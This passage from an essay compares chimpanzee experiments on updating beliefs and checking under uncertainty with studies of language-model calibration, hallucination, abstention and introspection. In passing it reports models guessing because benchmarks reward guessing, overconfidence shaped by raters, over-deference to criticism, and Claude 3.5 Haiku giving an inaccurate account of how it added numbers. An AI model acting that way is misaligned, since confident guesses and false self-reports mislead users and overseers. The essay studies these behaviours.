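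Krywko reports that the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases, and Engelmann says about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 67 to 75 per cent, with rational choices two or three times as common as others. In both accounts, the chimpanzees did much better than chance.

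A later experiment added a competitor that chose the opposite box. The 22 chimpanzees changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it was the other way round. This result is weaker than the others, because chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 4 per cent of the time.

### Beliefs about boxes or beliefs about beliefs

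The cognitive scientist Cathal O'Madagain, who wasn't involved in the study, told Live Science that the fifth experiment was the most important because the chimpanzees had to keep track of the original evidence. Engelmann told Scientific American (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*) that it was very hard to explain the chimpanzees' behaviour "without appealing to some notion of reflection".

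But a simpler explanation is that the chimpanzee sees the stone and concludes that it made the noise, so it has no particular reason to expect food in that box. This would be causal reasoning rather than metacognition, because the chimpanzee could do it without thinking about its own beliefs. It would still be impressive, because the chimpanzee would have to work out the hidden cause of a sound, which is the kind of understanding that Povinelli doubts apes have.

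Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, had already made this kind of objection to earlier animal experiments. They define metacognition as thought about one's own thought, such as "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer", as opposed to a thought about the line itself, such as "The left-hand line is longer". They accept that apes and monkeys make flexible decisions, but argue that researchers have been too quick to assume that these decisions need metacognition.

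### Looking before choosing

One of the disputed tests is older than the box experiments. In 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several tubes, either in front of an ape or behind a screen. The ape could bend down and look through the tubes but could choose only one. Apes looked more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. In a version with 11 chimpanzees and three tubes, when the food was hidden behind the screen, the chimpanzees chose correctly 82 per cent of the time if they looked first and 46 per cent if they didn't. Three of the 11 never looked in those trials.

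*Do apes know that they could be wrong?* (Call, 2010) gives two reasons to doubt that apes simply search until they see food. Apes that had looked into only one tube, and found it empty, sometimes chose the other without looking into it. Apes also looked in about 35 per cent of trials in which they had watched the experimenter hide the food a few seconds earlier. Call compares this to a traveller checking for a passport before a flight despite remembering packing it. People check more when they packed the night before, and less when they are only catching a train.

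Call tested whether apes' checking varies in a similar way, using 26 apes, eight of them chimpanzees:

- **Effort.** Some tubes lay at an angle that made them harder to look into. When chimpanzees had seen where the food went, the median share of trials in which they checked fell from 58 to 25 per cent. When they hadn't, it fell only from 100 to 92 per cent.
- **Delay.** Apes checked more often as the wait between hiding and choosing increased from five seconds to two minutes.
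- **Value.** They checked more often for a grape than for a less popular food, although they remembered the location of both equally well.

Carruthers and Williams think that searching needs only a question about the world, such as where the food is. A bird that searches its memory for a food store and finds nothing may start foraging without thinking "I don't know". They explain other supposed signs of metacognition as judgements of risk.

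A judgement of risk could produce all three of Call's results. Suppose a grape is worth 10 points to an ape, a piece of carrot is worth 2, and the effort of looking takes away 0.5. If the ape judges that there is a 90 per cent chance the food is in the left tube, looking removes a 10 per cent chance of losing it. That is worth 1 point for a grape but only 0.2 for a carrot, so the ape should check only for the grape. If the chance has dropped to 70 per cent after a long wait, looking is worth 0.6 even for the carrot, so the ape should check for that too. If the tubes are at an angle and the effort of looking takes away 2 points, the ape shouldn't check for a grape it saw going in, because looking is worth only 1. It should still check if it is guessing between two tubes, because looking is then worth 5.

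Those sums use the chance that the food is in a particular tube. An ape that thought about its own memory would use the chance that its memory was right, which is the same number. So we can't tell from checking whether the ape is thinking about where the food is or about its own memory.

Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment in which people took two similar tests. In one, which was like those given to monkeys, they could decline difficult questions. In the other, they rated their confidence in words. If both tests used the same awareness of uncertainty, people who were good at one should have been good at the other, but the correlation was nearly zero. Carruthers and Williams accept that people could still have two separate kinds of metacognition, one of which they share with animals, but see little reason to believe it.

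Other studies show that apes also respond to their own uncertainty in tasks that don't involve looking into tubes. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose a cup and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees were more likely to accept it when they hadn't seen where the food went. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, apes that received two equally strong but conflicting clues looked for more information, starting with the place they had first believed in. The evidence that apes search less when they can infer the answer is less consistent. In *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, only one of three chimpanzees did so when it could work out the answer from the containers it had already seen.

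Chimpanzees clearly act sensibly when their information is poor, and they notice when a clue is no longer useful. It is still unclear whether they also think about their own beliefs, and Gopnik and Hare were more confident about this than the experiments justify.

### Calibration

Researchers can ask a language model how sure it is, which they can't do with a chimpanzee. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident.

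Calibration alone doesn't show that a model knows which of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| B | 90% | 60 | 54 |
| B | 40% | 40 | 16 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but model A's calibration could come from its average score alone, without any information about particular answers. Someone who checks model B's 40 doubtful answers will find 24 of its 30 mistakes, while model A's confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

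*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Training may explain part of the difference. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a large multiple-choice exam before its final training, and noticeably less so afterwards. The final training can make a model sound overconfident because the people who rate its answers often prefer confident ones.

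### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up for the same reason students guess in exams. Some errors start in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out, so if a birthday appears only once in the training data, the model will often give a plausible but wrong date.

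Later training and testing could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing, so a developer who wants to top a leaderboard has a reason to train models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring. One way is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score is:

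p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only if the chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a mistake loses three points. A model with 80 per cent confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. A model guessing among four options has an expected score of −2 points, so it should answer "I don't know".

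OpenAI published an example alongside the paper, from a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher if only correct answers count, but it made almost three times as many mistakes. When the newer model answered, it was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini. If the newer model had declined questions at random, it would have lost about half of its correct answers. The comparison is imperfect because the two models may know different things, but it suggests that the newer one mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

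Some researchers see a deeper limit, and the *System Hallucination Scale* paper cites a proof that no language model can be correct on every possible input. But a model that can't answer every question correctly could still indicate when it is uncertain. The news report that Flam relied on was right that training rewards guessing, but a model that guesses for that reason may still have information about its own uncertainty.

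### Acting on uncertainty

A model can write "I'm not sure" because people often write it in similar contexts, so the phrase doesn't show that the model can judge its own knowledge. In 2025 the researcher Christopher Ackerman borrowed an idea from animal research and tested models' behaviour in games, ignoring what they said about themselves. In one game, a model could answer a question or pass it to a teammate, so a model with some sense of its own knowledge should pass along the questions it was likely to get wrong. In another, the model was told that its earlier answer to a question had been wrong, but couldn't see that answer. To avoid repeating it, the model had to work out what it would have said.

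Ackerman found increasingly strong evidence of both abilities in leading models released since early 2024, though the abilities were limited and varied with the context. Models with similar overall capability also differed in these abilities, which suggests that the later stages of training affect them.

The objection to the ape studies also applies to AI models. A model might pass on a question because the question looks obscure, without assessing its own knowledge. Researchers can test this by having a second model predict, from the questions alone, which ones the first will get wrong. If the first model's choices of which questions to pass on predict its mistakes better than the second model does, it probably has some information about itself that isn't in the questions.

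Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues ran an experiment in 2025 that resembles the chimpanzees' first two. A model answered a question with two options, then received advice from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and could change its answer. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview, departed from ideal reasoning in two ways. They were less likely to change an answer when they could see that they had already given it, but they also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed.

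On these results, the chimpanzees look more rational than the models. But chimpanzees have a lifetime of experience with sights and sounds, whereas the models had to judge a stranger's advice from a percentage. Chatbots' training also encourages them to agree with people, which could make them too ready to accept criticism. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Kumaran's experiment had no equivalent of the stone or the picture. A text version of the stone experiment would be a poor substitute, because the model could solve it as a reasoning puzzle about somebody else's boxes, or remember it from news coverage of the chimpanzees. A better test would give an agent evidence to act on. For example, the agent could read two temperature logs that point to different faults in a machine, and choose which part to repair. It would then learn either that the sensor behind one log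 was broken or, as an equivalent of the leaf, that someone had recently repainted that sensor. An agent that changed its mind only after learning that the sensor was broken would have matched the chimpanzees. The same objection would apply, because the agent might have reasoned only about the sensor and not about its own belief.

### Can models report their internal states?

Researchers can test metacognition more directly in AI models than in apes, because they can alter a network's internal activity and check whether the model detects the change. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters. Lindsey then added that pattern to the network while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly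 named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when nothing had been added. In some cases it reported the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it can't have inferred this from its own output.

One success in five is unreliable, but the model had to pick the right concept from a huge number of possibilities, so luck can't explain it. An artificial injection is also unlike anything that happens in normal use, and detecting one doesn't show that a model can explain how it reached an answer.

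Another Anthropic study from 2025 shows how wrong such explanations can be. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had apparently learned to explain addition from text written by people, without learning how its own network does it. Carruthers and Williams cite a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which found that people, too, are often poor at identifying what caused their own behaviour.

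### Where the tests match

| Ability | Chimpanzees | Language models | How closely the tests match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acting on uncertainty | More willing to swap a blind guess for a smaller, certain reward | Leading models since 2024 show some ability to pass on questions they would get wrong | Fairly closely |
| Weighing new evidence against old | Switched mainly when the new clue was stronger | GPT-4o and others clung to visible answers but gave too much weight to criticism | Partly, because the models got advice and the chimpanzees got sights and sounds |
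| Discounting discredited evidence | Switched after seeing the stone or the picture | Kumaran's experiment didn't test this | No match |
| Reporting internal states | Can't report them in words | Opus 4.1 named about 20% of injected concepts | No match |

Flam's contrast is too strong. Both chimpanzees and models can act on their uncertainty to some extent, and the evidence that either thinks about its own beliefs is incomplete. Chimpanzees have a better record of changing their minds for good reasons, though mainly in simple problems about food. The models' clearest fault is that they often give an answer when they should say "I don't know". Developers can reduce this fault by changing what they reward.

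A model's fluent statements about its uncertainty are weak evidence of metacognition by themselves, because its training text and the people who rated its answers both affect how confident it sounds. They become better evidence if the model expresses doubt mainly about answers that turn out to be wrong, and if it then acts on that doubt, for example by looking up a fact or asking for help. A chimpanzee meets the second condition when it bends down to look into a tube.
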